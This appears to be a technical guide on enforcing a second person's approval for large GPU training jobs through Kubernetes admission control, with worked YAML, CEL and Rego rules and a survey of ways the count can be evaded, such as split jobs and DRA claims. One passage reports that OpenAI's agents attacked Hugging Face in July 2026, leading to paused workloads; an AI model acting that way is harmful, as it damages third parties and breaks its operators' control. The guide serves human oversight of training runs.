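# Kubernetes admission control as an approval gate for GPU training jobs

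## How a training job reaches GPUs in Kubernetes, and where it can be refused

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of networked machines, called a cluster. Users describe the work they want done, and Kubernetes finds machines for it, starts it and restarts it when it fails. AI developers use it to train models on graphics processing units (GPUs). Every ordinary request to create or change something in the cluster goes to one component, the API server. After the API server has identified and authorised the requester, it can still alter or refuse the request at a stage called admission control. A developer that wants to prevent employees from starting large training runs without a second person's approval needs somewhere to enforce that rule in software, and admission control is the obvious candidate.

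One reason to require a second person's approval is that an insider with the right credentials could misuse a large cluster's computing power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Another reason is that a run may go ahead before anyone has examined its risks closely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and behaviour that scores well is strengthened.) OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

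卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that under the guidelines a member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer before the case goes to senior leaders. Those leaders include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that they are not all held at one level of management. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the deployment of a finished model. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also required a safety review before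 a model could advance from research to internal deployment, or from there to the public. That review happens at a different time from the launch of a training run.

If a veto is only written down and nothing in the cluster enforces it, an engineer in a hurry can still run the job, and so can anyone who has stolen the engineer's credentials.

### A job of 512 GPUs

Suppose that a researcher wants to train a model on 512 GPUs. The smallest unit that Kubernetes runs is a pod, which is one or more containers (packaged programs) placed together on one machine. She needs 64 pods with 8 GPUs each, and she does not create them one by one. She writes a Job, a Kubernetes object that asks for a number of pods to run to completion and that contains a template for them. Stripped to its essentials, hers looks like this:

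```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: train-large
  namespace: research
spec:
  parallelism: 64
  completions: 64
  template:
    spec:
      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
      - name: trainer
        image: registry.example.com/trainer:1
        resources:
          limits:
            nvidia.com/gpu: 8
```

The `parallelism` field sets how many pods run at once, and everything under `template` describes a single pod. The `namespace` is a named partition of the cluster, usually one per team, with its own permissions and quotas. In this cluster, a second person must approve any job of 128 GPUs or more, and nobody has yet approved the researcher's job, which requests 512.

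### From submission to storage

She sends the Job with `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line tool. A program could send the same Job through a client library or as a plain web request. According to the Kubernetes documentation on API access, requests go through the same stages however they are sent, and whether they come from people or service accounts (identities for programs).

The API server first authenticates the request. It runs one or more modules that examine client certificates, passwords or tokens, trying each in turn until one succeeds. If none does, the server rejects the request with HTTP error 401. Successful authentication gives the server a username and sometimes a list of groups. Kubernetes has no User object and stores no information about users in its API, so an approval rule that requires a second person can only check for a second username. Nothing in the cluster shows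 whether one employee holds two accounts or whether a colleague has lent out a token.

Authorisation comes next and depends on the username, the action and the object affected. In the documentation's example, a user called Bob may read pods in one namespace. The API server refuses his requests to create objects there or to read from another namespace. If a cluster runs several authorisation modules, any one of them can approve a request, and the API server returns error 403 if all of them deny it.

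The researcher passes this stage because an administrator has given her permission to create Jobs in the `research` namespace for her work. The permission covers a Job with 512 GPUs as well as a Job with one, because the number of GPUs is part of the Job's contents, which authorisation modules do not receive. An administrator could limit this permission to a few approvers, but then the approvers would have to submit every small experiment as well.

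Unlike authorisation modules, admission control modules receive the contents of the object, so they can accept a small Job and refuse a large one from the same user in the same namespace. Also unlike in authorisation, a single refusal ends the request, even if other modules would have accepted it. Operators can therefore add an approval rule without worrying that an older, more permissive rule will override it. Admission control applies to requests that create, modify, delete or connect to an object, but not to requests that only read one.

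Operators could not always write such rules themselves. Kubernetes' *Extensible Admission is Beta* (2018) recounts that admission was limited to compiled code until the project opened it to webhooks, which reached beta in version 1.9. An admission webhook makes the API server consult a service outside its own process. That service may alter the object if the webhook is mutating, but may only accept or refuse it if the webhook is validating.

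Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* sets out the order. Mutating webhooks run first. They might add a default resource limit to the researcher's pods, or an extra container that collects logs. The API server then checks the altered object against its own rules for that kind of object, and would reject a Job that asked for a negative number of pods. Validating webhooks run last. (The general overview of API access is coarser and puts the API server's own check after all of admission.)

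An approval rule belongs in the validating phase, when all changes to the Job are finished and the version being checked is the one the API server will store. Mutating webhooks run in no dependable order, according to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, and a later one can overwrite an earlier one's changes. A size check that ran as a mutating webhook might pass a Job of 8 pods before another webhook raised the number to 64.

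The API server then sends a message called an AdmissionReview to the policy service, the program that handles webhook requests. The message contains the requester's username and groups, the operation (here, a creation), the namespace and the Job itself. The service calculates that the Job requests 512 GPUs, looks for an approval, finds none and sets the `allowed` field in its response to `false`. It can add an error code and an explanation, so the researcher sees that jobs of 128 GPUs or more need approval. Gatekeeper and Kyverno are ready-made policy services, while a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy lets the API server evaluate the rule itself.

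If every check had accepted the Job, the API server would have written it to the cluster's object store. After a refusal, the store contains no Job, so the rest of Kubernetes has nothing to act on and no GPUs are allocated. This is the easiest point at which to stop the run, because nothing has started and the researcher can submit the same file again once she has approval.

### From the stored Job to running pods

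A stored Job is only a description and uses no GPUs. The Job controller turns it into pods. A controller is a program that watches objects and creates or changes others to match them. The Job controller reads the template and sends the API server requests to create 64 pods. Each request goes through authentication, authorisation and admission.

This second check applies even to Kubernetes' own controllers, as an example on the good-practices page shows. A webhook accepts new pods only if they have a certain label, but the webhook's own service runs in pods without it. When the machine under one of those pods fails, the controller responsible tries to create a replacement elsewhere, and the webhook refuses it.

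The Job is a better object for the approval rule to check than its pods, because it has the total number of GPUs and the name of the person requesting them. In the 512-GPU job, each of the 64 pods requests 8 GPUs, far below the threshold of 128, so a rule that checked pods one at a time would pass them all. The pod requests also carry the controller's username, not the researcher's, so a rule based on the requester would check the wrong user. If the rule did refuse the pods, the researcher would already have been told that her Job was created, and would be left with a Job that has no pods. Pods still need checking, because a user with permission to create them directly could submit 64 without a Job.

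As soon as the pods exist, the standard Kubernetes scheduler starts assigning each one to a machine with 8 free GPUs. It doesn't check whether anyone approved the run. Placing pods immediately suits training poorly, according to CoreWeave's *Kueue*, because the pods of a training job often have to run simultaneously to make any progress. If the cluster had only 40 suitable machines free, 40 of the researcher's pods could occupy 320 GPUs while they waited for the other 24. Kueue, a queueing system for Kubernetes, addresses this by holding the whole job until there is room for it, so it could also hold a job until someone approves it.

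In the last step, an agent called the kubelet on each machine starts the containers of the pods that the scheduler has assigned there, and training begins. The kubelet can also start a static pod from a file on the machine's own disk without an instruction from the API server, so admission control cannot prevent that pod from starting.

From here on the run may last for weeks, and admission control plays no further part unless somebody sends a new request. A discrepancy in the accounts of OpenAI's guidelines therefore matters. 卜 refers to documentation before a run starts or continues, whereas the sentence in OpenAI's own post mentions only continuing. Admission control can directly enforce a requirement that applies before a run starts. It can enforce one that applies before a run continues only if continuing involves a request that the rule covers, for instance because the team stops the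 run at a saved checkpoint and submits a new Job to resume it.

### What AI developers have published about their own clusters

Among recent accounts, the clearest public description of training on Kubernetes comes from Runway, a company that trains video generation models. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026), by two of its platform engineers, describes large GPU clusters on which several teams run pretraining jobs lasting many weeks alongside short experiments and live services. Runway uses Kueue to decide whether a job should start, before its pods exist, and the ordinary scheduler to decide where the pods go. This structure is very close to the gate that an approval rule needs, but Kueue admits jobs based on quota. If the queue to which a researcher submits a job has enough GPUs available, Kueue admits it, and if not, the job waits.

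Kafonek and Dorsey mention no person who has to approve a job. They wanted to keep expensive hardware busy while honouring teams' reservations, and they report that GPU utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points. As they describe the system, a 512-GPU job would simply start if its team had 512 GPUs free in its reservation. A second automatic gate blocks any configuration change that would push total reservations above the cluster's fixed capacity, but it doesn't involve human judgement about a run either.

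CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, claims that a number of "world-class AI labs" use Kueue for training on its Kubernetes service. CoreWeave is advertising the service and doesn't name the labs, so the claim is decent evidence that such customers exist, but poor evidence of how many there are or how they govern their launches.

OpenAI has come closer to approving work job by job, at least for a time. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused research-cluster workloads that ran frontier models and could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and in August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The later guidelines,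 as reported, do not show how the clusters enforced these decisions. They provide for software that automatically pauses a run when staff leave a priority alert unanswered, but the only barrier to starting a run is the leaders' veto.

No AI developer says in these accounts that it uses Kubernetes admission control to hold large training jobs for a second person's approval. The accounts cover only a few companies, though, and don't describe how Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI control launches on their own clusters.

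## Recognising a large GPU request

The approval rule applies to any job of 128 GPUs or more, but a Kubernetes Job has no field for its total number of GPUs. The researcher's file lists 64 pods in one place and 8 GPUs per pod in another, so the rule has to multiply them. Other kinds of workload keep these numbers in different fields, or in a separate object that the submitted file refers to only by name.

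The rule should measure how many GPUs one workload can hold at once. Approvers care about how capable or dangerous the resulting model could be, and the GPU count is a rough proxy for that because it ignores the type of GPU and the length of the run. But the rule can usually calculate the count before the workload starts.

### Containers, pods and Jobs

In the older and still common form of request, users specify the number of GPUs for each container. An administrator first installs the GPU vendor's device plugin, a program that reports each machine's GPUs to Kubernetes. Containers can then request `nvidia.com/gpu` or `amd.com/gpu`. Kubernetes' *Schedule GPUs* tells users to put the number under `limits`, and Kubernetes uses the limit as the request if they don't specify one. The rule should therefore check `limits`. If it checked only `requests`, it would miss the GPUs in the researcher's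 Job as she wrote it.

A pod's GPU total is the sum over its containers. If a pod has two containers that request 4 GPUs each, a rule that reads only the first would count 4 GPUs instead of 8, and would undercount the whole job by half. Init containers run one after another before the main containers start, so they matter only if one of them requests more GPUs than the main containers together. Sidecars are init containers that keep running, so they do belong in the sum. Adding up every container, including init containers, is simpler and at worst sends a few jobs to an approver unnecessarily.

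For a Job, the rule multiplies the pod's total by the number of pods that can run at once:

```
GPUs in a Job = min(parallelism, completions) × GPUs per pod
```

For the researcher's Job, this gives 64 × 8 = 512 GPUs. The rule takes the minimum of `parallelism` and `completions` because `completions` is the number of pods that must finish successfully. With 640 completions, her Job would run ten times as many pods over its life but still hold 512 GPUs at a time. With 4 completions, it would never run more than 4 pods at once, using 32 GPUs. If she omitted `completions`, the rule would use `parallelism` alone, and if she omitted both, Kubernetes would run one pod.

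A Job can briefly exceed this figure. By default, the Job controller creates a replacement as soon as a pod starts terminating, so the old and new pods run at the same time (Barbetta, Leon Bellido and colleagues, 2025, *Kubernetes v1.34*). A Job of 120 GPUs might briefly hold 128 if one of its pods failed while other machines were free. The rule can prevent this by requiring `podReplacementPolicy: Failed`, which makes the replacement wait until the old pod has stopped completely. The overlap is too short to matter much for training.

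The same GPU threshold has very different effects on pods and on Jobs. On machines with 8 GPUs, an ordinary pod that requests 128 cannot start, so a threshold of 128 per pod would never catch a job that could run. Lowering the pod threshold to 8 would catch the researcher's job, but also every experiment that uses one full machine, and only a rule on the Job can distinguish the two.

### Groups of Jobs and custom job types

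Large training runs often consist of more than one Job. JobSet, an add-on to Kubernetes, defines an object that creates several Jobs together. It lists groups of identical Jobs under `replicatedJobs`, and each group has a Job template and a number of `replicas`. The formula gains another factor and a sum:

```
GPUs in a JobSet = sum over all groups of
                   replicas × min(parallelism, completions) × GPUs per pod
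```

Suppose the researcher reorganises her run for reinforcement learning. Six Jobs train the model and two Jobs generate its attempts at tasks, and each Job has 8 pods with 8 GPUs each. The JobSet needs 6 × 8 × 8 + 2 × 8 × 8 = 512 GPUs, as before. A rule that covered only Jobs would receive eight requests from the JobSet controller, calculate 64 GPUs for each and accept them all.

If some groups start only after others have finished, the sum overstates peak GPU use. This error is better for an approval rule than an underestimate, because it leads to an unnecessary approval rather than letting an unapproved run through. If the rule counts GPUs at both the JobSet and Job levels, it will check Jobs of 128 GPUs or more again when the controller creates them from an approved JobSet, so those Jobs need to inherit the approval.

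Kubeflow Trainer, a system for running training jobs on Kubernetes, lets users submit a TrainJob without specifying how many GPUs it needs. The fields for the number of machines (`numNodes`) and the resources for each (`resourcesPerNode`) are optional. If a user omits them, Trainer takes the values from a training runtime, a reusable template that the TrainJob refers to by name. The same TrainJob could therefore request 8 GPUs in one cluster and 512 in another. Trainer turns the TrainJob into a JobSet with explicit numbers, so a rule on JobSets will catch the large run, but only after the API server has accepted the TrainJob.

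Ray is a framework for distributed Python programs. A RayJob describes a program and usually also the RayCluster that will run it, which has one head pod and several groups of workers. According to Kueue's *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, a RayJob's pods belong to the RayCluster, whereas those of a JobSet or TrainJob belong to an ordinary child Job. A RayJob may also create a Job, but only a small one that submits the program and normally requests no GPUs, so a rule on Jobs would miss the GPUs the cluster requests. If the cluster can grow automatically, a rule for Ray should use each worker group's `maxReplicas`, since the initial number of workers could be zero.

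| Object | Where the number of pods is | Where the GPUs per pod are |
|---|---|---|
| Job | `parallelism`, `completions` | the pod template |
| JobSet | `replicas` of each group, times the pods of its Job | the pod template inside each Job template |
| TrainJob (Kubeflow Trainer) | `numNodes`, or the training runtime | `resourcesPerNode`, or the training runtime |
| PyTorchJob (older Kubeflow) | `replicas` of the master and of the workers | a pod template for each |
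| RayCluster, RayJob | one head, plus `maxReplicas` × `numOfHosts` for each worker group | a pod template for each group |
| Deployment, StatefulSet | `replicas` | the pod template |

The table can't be complete, because anyone with sufficient permissions can add a new type of object to a cluster, along with a controller that creates pods from it. A rule that checks only the listed types will let new ones through. A safer rule also checks pods, and accepts a pod with GPUs only if the request to create it comes from the account of a controller whose objects the rule already counts. Users can then run GPU work only through object types that somebody has written a formula for. This also blocks the 64 pods a user might create by hand.

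### Requests that contain no count

All of these formulas assume that the pod template includes a number of GPUs, but with Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) it doesn't have to. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation* describes a system modelled on the way pods obtain storage. An administrator or hardware driver defines a DeviceClass, a category of devices such as NVIDIA GPUs. A user writes a ResourceClaim that requests devices from that class, and the pod refers to the claim by name. If every pod needs its own devices, the user instead writes a ResourceClaimTemplate, from which Kubernetes generates a separate claim for each pod.

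The researcher could rewrite her request in this form. She would first create a template:

```yaml
apiVersion: resource.k8s.io/v1
kind: ResourceClaimTemplate
metadata:
  name: trainer-devices
  namespace: research
spec:
  spec:
    devices:
      requests:
      - name: gpu
        exactly:
          deviceClassName: gpu.nvidia.com
          count: 8
```

The pod template in her Job would then contain only this:

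```yaml
    spec:
      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
      - name: trainer
        image: registry.example.com/trainer:1
        resources:
          claims:
          - name: gpu
      resourceClaims:
      - name: gpu
        resourceClaimTemplateName: trainer-devices
```

The Job still has 64 pods, and each still receives 8 GPUs, but neither the 8 nor `nvidia.com/gpu` appears in it. A rule that reads only the `nvidia.com/gpu` count would calculate 64 × 0 = 0 and accept the Job. She may not be trying to evade the rule, because this is a normal way to request GPUs in a cluster with a DRA driver for them.

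DRA became stable in Kubernetes 1.34. In the official announcement of that release, Barbetta and colleagues list the core of DRA among the stable features and say that its API is now available by default. A separate post on DRA (Kubernetes, 2025) gives the same version. The Kubernetes documentation and a tutorial published by the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, give 1.35 instead. The later version may reflect a further step, since the documentation adds that operators can no longer switch the feature off. Anyone writing an approval rule for version 1.34 or later should assume that users can create claims.

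Claims for GPUs work only if the cluster has a driver that offers GPUs through DRA, and many clusters still use device plugins. The CNCF tutorial turns off NVIDIA's device plugin and installs NVIDIA's DRA driver, which creates separate classes for whole GPUs, GPU partitions and GPUs assigned to virtual machines. After a complete switch like this, a rule based on `nvidia.com/gpu` might never match anything, and an administrator who saw that it had refused nothing could conclude that nobody was launching large jobs.

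The newest release, Kubernetes 1.37, makes the transition to DRA easier for users but slightly harder for rule writers. Administrators can now attach a name like `nvidia.com/gpu` to a DeviceClass as a stable feature, so old job files keep working while DRA supplies the devices (Kubernetes, 2026). According to Kubernetes' *Assign Extended Resources to a Container*, the same resource name can come from a device plugin on some machines and from DRA on others. A rule that reads the count handles all of these requests correctly.

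The same feature also lets a user request devices of any class without writing a claim, by putting the prefix `deviceclass.resource.kubernetes.io/` before the class name. For example, the researcher's pods could request 8 of `deviceclass.resource.kubernetes.io/gpu.nvidia.com` under `limits`. A rule that looks only for `nvidia.com/gpu` would miss this request, so the rule has to check for the prefix and every other resource name that an administrator has attached to a GPU class.

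### Counting GPUs across both forms

A rule that covers counts and claims needs to add up three quantities. The total for a Job is

```
GPUs in a Job = pods × (L + T) + S
```

where `pods` is the smaller of `parallelism` and `completions`, `L` is the number of GPUs under `limits` in one pod, `T` is the number that one pod requests through claim templates, and `S` is the number in claims that the pods refer to directly. The researcher's rewritten Job gives 64 × (0 + 8) + 0 = 512.

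`S` is not multiplied because pods that refer to the same ResourceClaim share its devices. In one of the CNCF examples, four pods take turns on a single GPU through one claim, so multiplying would count that GPU four times. Containers within a pod can also share a claim. In another example, two containers refer to the same claim and report the same GPU serial number. The rule should therefore count the claims listed for the pod, not each container's reference to them.

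The rule must look up a second object to find `T` and `S`, because the Job contains only its name. In each claim or template, the rule reads the fields that Kubernetes' *ResourceClaim* defines for every device request. `deviceClassName` gives the class, and `count` gives the number of devices, which defaults to one. A request that sets `allocationMode` to `All` contains no number, because it asks for every matching device in a pool, commonly the devices of one machine. A request can also list alternatives under `firstAvailable`, such as one large GPU or, failing that, two small ones. The scheduler chooses between them after admission, so the rule has to assume the largest.

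Kueue has the same counting problem with its quotas, and it does not admit workloads that have pods referring directly to a ResourceClaim, that request GPUs in `All` mode, or that list alternatives asking for different numbers of devices. Kueue has to count devices exactly. An approval rule can be more lenient because it only has to establish whether a job might reach 128 GPUs, and an upper limit is enough for that.

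If every machine in a cluster has 8 GPUs and DRA offers only whole GPUs attached to a single machine, a pod can hold at most 8 GPUs, whatever its claims contain, because it runs on one machine. The rule could count every pod with a GPU claim as using 8 GPUs and require approval for any Job that runs 16 or more such pods at once. This would stop the researcher's 64 pods without looking up the GPU count in their template. It would also stop a harmless job of 16 pods with one GPU each, so a team that runs many small pods would probably prefer the exact lookup.

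The exact lookup can miss a large request because a user may create or replace the claim template after the check. If a user submits a Job before its template exists, the pods wait for it. A user might also delete a template for 1 GPU and create one for 8 under the same name, and pods created afterwards would receive 8. The rule should refuse a Job whose template it can't find, and administrators should restrict who may create and delete templates. The specification of a ResourceClaim, by contrast, cannot change after the claim is created.

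The name of a class also doesn't reliably show whether it contains GPUs. The ResourceClaim reference suggests that administrators who don't want restrictions can create an empty class, from which users select any device by its properties. The rule should therefore keep a list of classes known to contain no GPUs, such as those for network cards, and treat every other class as GPUs. Some pods legitimately request all the high-speed network cards on their machine in `All` mode, so Kueue has an experimental setting to exclude such classes from its quotas. Kueue's documentation warns that a GPU class excluded by mistake won't count towards the quota. Similarly, a GPU class added to the approval rule's list by mistake would bypass approval.

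A DRA device can also be a fraction of a GPU, or several GPUs in several machines. A claim with a count of 1 could therefore cover a whole rack, which would also bypass the simple limit of 8 GPUs per pod. A pod group, which ties related pods together, can hold a claim that all its pods share, although this feature was still off by default in version 1.37. Administrators can handle most of these cases by weighting each class by the number of GPUs in its largest device. Claims with administrative access need separate treatment because they give a pod devices that other workloads are already using. Kubernetes allows them only in specially labelled namespaces, and the `research` namespace should not have that label.

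Even a perfect GPU count is a poor measure of computing power. In the CNCF's small test cluster, a user who requested one NVIDIA GPU could get either a Tesla T10 with 16 GiB of memory or an RTX A5000 with about 22 GiB, and learned which only after the pod had started. Both count the same towards a threshold of 128 GPUs. The operator of a cluster with several generations of hardware could create a class for each and weight them by speed, but that would be worth the trouble only if the speeds differed greatly.

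### Split jobs, long jobs and inference

Suppose the researcher submits four separate Jobs, each with 15 pods and 120 GPUs. Each Job is below the threshold, but together they hold 480 GPUs. They might be independent experiments that compare settings, which is ordinary research and should perhaps go ahead without approval. They might also be parts of one training run whose processes find each other over the network. The program inside the container can obtain the addresses of the other processes after it starts, so the Job objects could be identical in both cases, and a rule that examines one Job at a time cannot distinguish them.

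Lowering the threshold makes splitting more work but doesn't prevent it. With pods of 8 GPUs, the largest Job that needs no approval has 120 GPUs, so the researcher would need five Jobs to reach 512 GPUs, four with 13 pods and one with 12. If the threshold were 64, she would need ten Jobs, and everyone else would need approval for any job of 8 full machines.

A better response is to count the GPUs in the new request together with those in all the Jobs that the same user or team already has. The rule then depends on the state of the cluster as well as on the submitted object. It can fail when several requests arrive together, because each check may run before the API server has stored the other Jobs. It would also stop the four independent experiments. A limit on the namespace's total could stop them too, but it would at least cap the number of GPUs a team could assemble from small Jobs.

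A small job that runs for months also escapes the threshold. A Job with 64 GPUs that runs for 120 days uses 184,320 GPU-hours, the same as the researcher's 512 GPUs would use in 15 days, but the rule stops only the 512-GPU job. The smaller job can't always replace the larger one, since a model may be too large to train on 64 GPUs and few teams want to wait four months. But for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on an existing model, a modest number of GPUs over a long period could be enough for a significant training run.

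A rule on a single Job can address part of this problem. Jobs have an optional field, `activeDeadlineSeconds`, that sets how long they can run before Kubernetes stops them. The rule could require every GPU Job to set this limit, multiply the limit by the number of GPUs, and require approval above a certain number of GPU-hours. With a threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours, a Job of 64 GPUs could run for about 32 days without approval. The user could then save a checkpoint and submit another Job that continues from it. The second Job looks new, so the rule would need a record of earlier runs and a way to connect them. Users can also change the size of some workloads after the API server has accepted them, so the rule has to check updates as well as new objects.

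The rule may also stop a large inference service, which it was never meant to cover. Suppose a company serves a finished model with a Deployment, the usual Kubernetes object for programs that run indefinitely. With 32 pods of 8 GPUs each, the service uses 256 GPUs but trains nothing. Exempting Deployments would let it through, but a training program can run in a Deployment too. The object type doesn't reveal what kind of work a program does. In the CNCF tutorial, one Deployment stands in for an inference service and another runs a physics benchmark, and a company might run inference over a large set of documents as a Job.

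The API server receives the name of a container image, a command and some settings, but it doesn't run the program or examine what the program does to a model's weights. A label such as `purpose: inference` would record only what the submitter claims. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because it uses inference to generate the attempts the model learns from, and those inference pods may be in a separate Deployment from the training Job.

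The most workable policy is to apply the threshold to every GPU workload and give known inference services a standing approval for a particular image and size. This avoids having to infer what each workload is for. Approvers would review a service when it first appears and when it grows, which would be a burden in a cluster where services change size many times a day. There, the operator could run inference in exempt namespaces where researchers have no permission to create anything, so that the exemption depends on who can submit work rather than how they label it.

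## The same approval rule in ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, Gatekeeper and Kyverno

The simplest approval rule relies on an annotation, a free-form key and value that users can attach to any Kubernetes object. In the example cluster, the rule would refuse a Job of 128 GPUs or more unless its `example.com/approved-by` annotation has a value. A researcher who can create her own Job can also add this annotation, so by itself it doesn't prove that anyone approved the run. The rule is still enough to compare the three mechanisms, because any approval rule has to calculate the Job's size and look for a sign of approval.

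The versions below cover only Jobs whose containers request `nvidia.com/gpu`. Other workload types and DRA claims need the additional formulas already described.

### ValidatingAdmissionPolicy

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy is a cluster object containing conditions that the API server evaluates itself. Administrators write the conditions in the Common Expression Language (CEL), which by design has no open-ended loops. The API server also caps how much computation an expression may use, so a badly written rule is unlikely to tie up the server, which every other request depends on. The feature has been stable since version 1.30, according to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*.

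The whole rule fits in one policy:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: large-gpu-jobs.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["batch"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["jobs"]
  variables:
  - name: pods
    expression: >-
      has(object.spec.completions) &&
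      object.spec.completions < object.spec.parallelism
      ? object.spec.completions : object.spec.parallelism
  - name: containers
    expression: >-
      object.spec.template.spec.containers +
      object.spec.template.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])
  - name: gpusPerPod
    expression: >-
      variables.containers.map(c, quantity(
      c.?resources.?limits[?'nvidia.com/gpu'].orValue('0')
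      ).asInteger()).sum()
  - name: gpus
    expression: "variables.pods * variables.gpusPerPod"
  - name: approver
    expression: >-
      object.metadata.?annotations[?'example.com/approved-by'].orValue('')
  validations:
  - expression: "variables.gpus < 128 || variables.approver != ''"
    reason: Forbidden
    messageExpression: >-
      'Job requests ' + string(variables.gpus) +
      ' GPUs. Jobs of 128 GPUs or more need approval.'
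```

`matchConstraints` limits the policy to requests that create or change a Job. The `variables` calculate the total in steps. `pods` is the smaller of `parallelism` and `completions`, and `containers` combines the main and init containers into one list. `gpusPerPod` uses each container's GPU limit, or zero if it has none. It needs the `quantity` function because the API server passes resource amounts to CEL as text, so the researcher's `8` arrives as `"8"`. The Job passes only if the expression under `validations` is true.

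By itself this policy has no effect. The administrator also has to create a binding, which puts the policy into force and sets what happens when a Job fails it:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: large-gpu-jobs
spec:
  policyName: large-gpu-jobs.example.com
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

When the researcher submits her Job, the API server finds that the request creates a Job and that the binding has no selector to restrict it to certain namespaces, so it evaluates the policy. Her `completions` is 64, which is not smaller than her `parallelism` of 64, so `pods` is 64. Her pod template has one container, `trainer`, and its limit gives 8 for `gpusPerPod`. The product is 512. She has no annotation, so `approver` is an empty string. Both halves of the final expression are false, and the API server refuses the Job with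 error 403 and this explanation:

```
ValidatingAdmissionPolicy 'large-gpu-jobs.example.com' with binding
'large-gpu-jobs' denied request: Job requests 512 GPUs. Jobs of 128
GPUs or more need approval.
```

The Job would have passed this policy with 15 pods, because a request for 120 GPUs makes the first half of the expression true. It would also have passed with 64 pods and the annotation, which makes the second half true.

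If the policy didn't cover updates, the researcher could submit the Job with a `parallelism` of 8, which is 64 GPUs, and then raise `parallelism` to 64, which is 512 GPUs. But if the policy checks every update and an unapproved Job with 512 GPUs is already running when it comes into force, the API server will refuse later edits to that Job, including one that would suspend it. The administrator can avoid this by checking an update only if it increases the number of GPUs. CEL makes the stored version of the Job available as `oldObject`, so the policy can calculate the totals before and after the update.

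`Deny` is one of three actions. `Warn` accepts the Job and sends the user a warning, and `Audit` accepts it and records the failure in the cluster's audit log. An administrator could begin with `[Warn, Audit]`, see which teams the rule would have stopped, and then change the binding to `Deny`.

The `failurePolicy` field is for errors, such as an expression that the API server can't evaluate. The binding's actions apply to every false result, according to the Kubernetes documentation, and Red Hat's *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy [admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1]* confirms this. An earlier sentence on the same Kubernetes page suggests otherwise, that `failurePolicy` decides what happens when an expression is false. Setting it to `Ignore` would not let the researcher's unapproved Job through, as long as the expression evaluated normally.

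A binding can also attach a parameter object to a policy. In the documentation's example, one policy limits replicas to 3 in test namespaces and 100 elsewhere. The administrator could likewise set the approval threshold at 128 GPUs for `research` and 32 for other teams. If two bindings with different thresholds covered the same Job, it would have to pass under both, so the lower threshold would apply.

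### Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper is a policy service that runs in its own pods and receives requests from the API server through a webhook. It evaluates rules with Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine. Kubernetes' *OPA Gatekeeper* (2019) explains that Gatekeeper was created to let users customise admission through configuration instead of code, and to let rules depend on the cluster's state as well as the submitted object.

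Gatekeeper divides a rule into two objects. A ConstraintTemplate contains the logic and defines which settings it accepts. A Constraint supplies the settings and selects the objects to check. Open Policy Agent's *How to use Gatekeeper* compares the settings to function arguments. One team can therefore write the GPU calculation, and administrators of several clusters can apply it with different thresholds.

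The usual language for a template is Rego, which OPA also uses outside Kubernetes. The logic of the approval rule looks like this in Rego:

```rego
package gpujobapproval

spec := input.review.object.spec

pods := min([spec.parallelism,
             object.get(spec, "completions", spec.parallelism)])

container[c] { c := spec.template.spec.containers[_] }
container[c] { c := spec.template.spec.initContainers[_] }

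gpus_per_pod := sum([n |
  container[c]
  n := to_number(c.resources.limits["nvidia.com/gpu"])
])

approved {
  input.review.object.metadata.annotations["example.com/approved-by"] != ""
}

violation[{"msg": msg}] {
  gpus := pods * gpus_per_pod
  gpus >= input.parameters.threshold
  not approved
  msg := sprintf("Job requests %v GPUs. Jobs of %v GPUs or more need approval.",
                 [gpus, input.parameters.threshold])
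}
```

Unlike the CEL expression, which describes an acceptable Job, the Rego rule describes a violation. If all the conditions inside `violation` hold, Gatekeeper adds the message to a list of violations. The Job passes if the list is empty. For the researcher's Job, the total of 512 is above the threshold of 128 and `approved` does not hold, so the list contains one message.

The administrator puts this code into a ConstraintTemplate that defines a new kind of object, here called `GpuJobApproval`, with a whole-number setting called `threshold`. The Constraint is then short:

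```yaml
apiVersion: constraints.gatekeeper.sh/v1beta1
kind: GpuJobApproval
metadata:
  name: large-gpu-jobs
spec:
  enforcementAction: deny
  match:
    kinds:
    - apiGroups: ["batch"]
      kinds: ["Job"]
  parameters:
    threshold: 128
```

If a Job violates a Constraint whose `enforcementAction` is `deny`, the default, Gatekeeper refuses it. With `warn`, Gatekeeper accepts the Job and the researcher sees the message. With `dryrun`, it accepts the Job and only records the violation. Some published collections of rules start in `dryrun`, including cloudoperators' *OPA Gatekeeper Config*, where every policy defaults to it and blocks nothing until an administrator changes the setting. That is sensible for a first installation, but it makes a list of installed Constraints poor evidence that a cluster enforces anything, so an auditor would have to check the `enforcementAction` of each one.

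Gatekeeper also audits objects that are already in the cluster, so it can report a large unapproved Job that predates the rule. Open Policy Agent's *The gator CLI* says that an audit has no information about the original request, such as the username. A rule that compared the requester with the approver would therefore not work in an audit, but the annotation rule does because the GPU count and the annotation are part of the Job itself.

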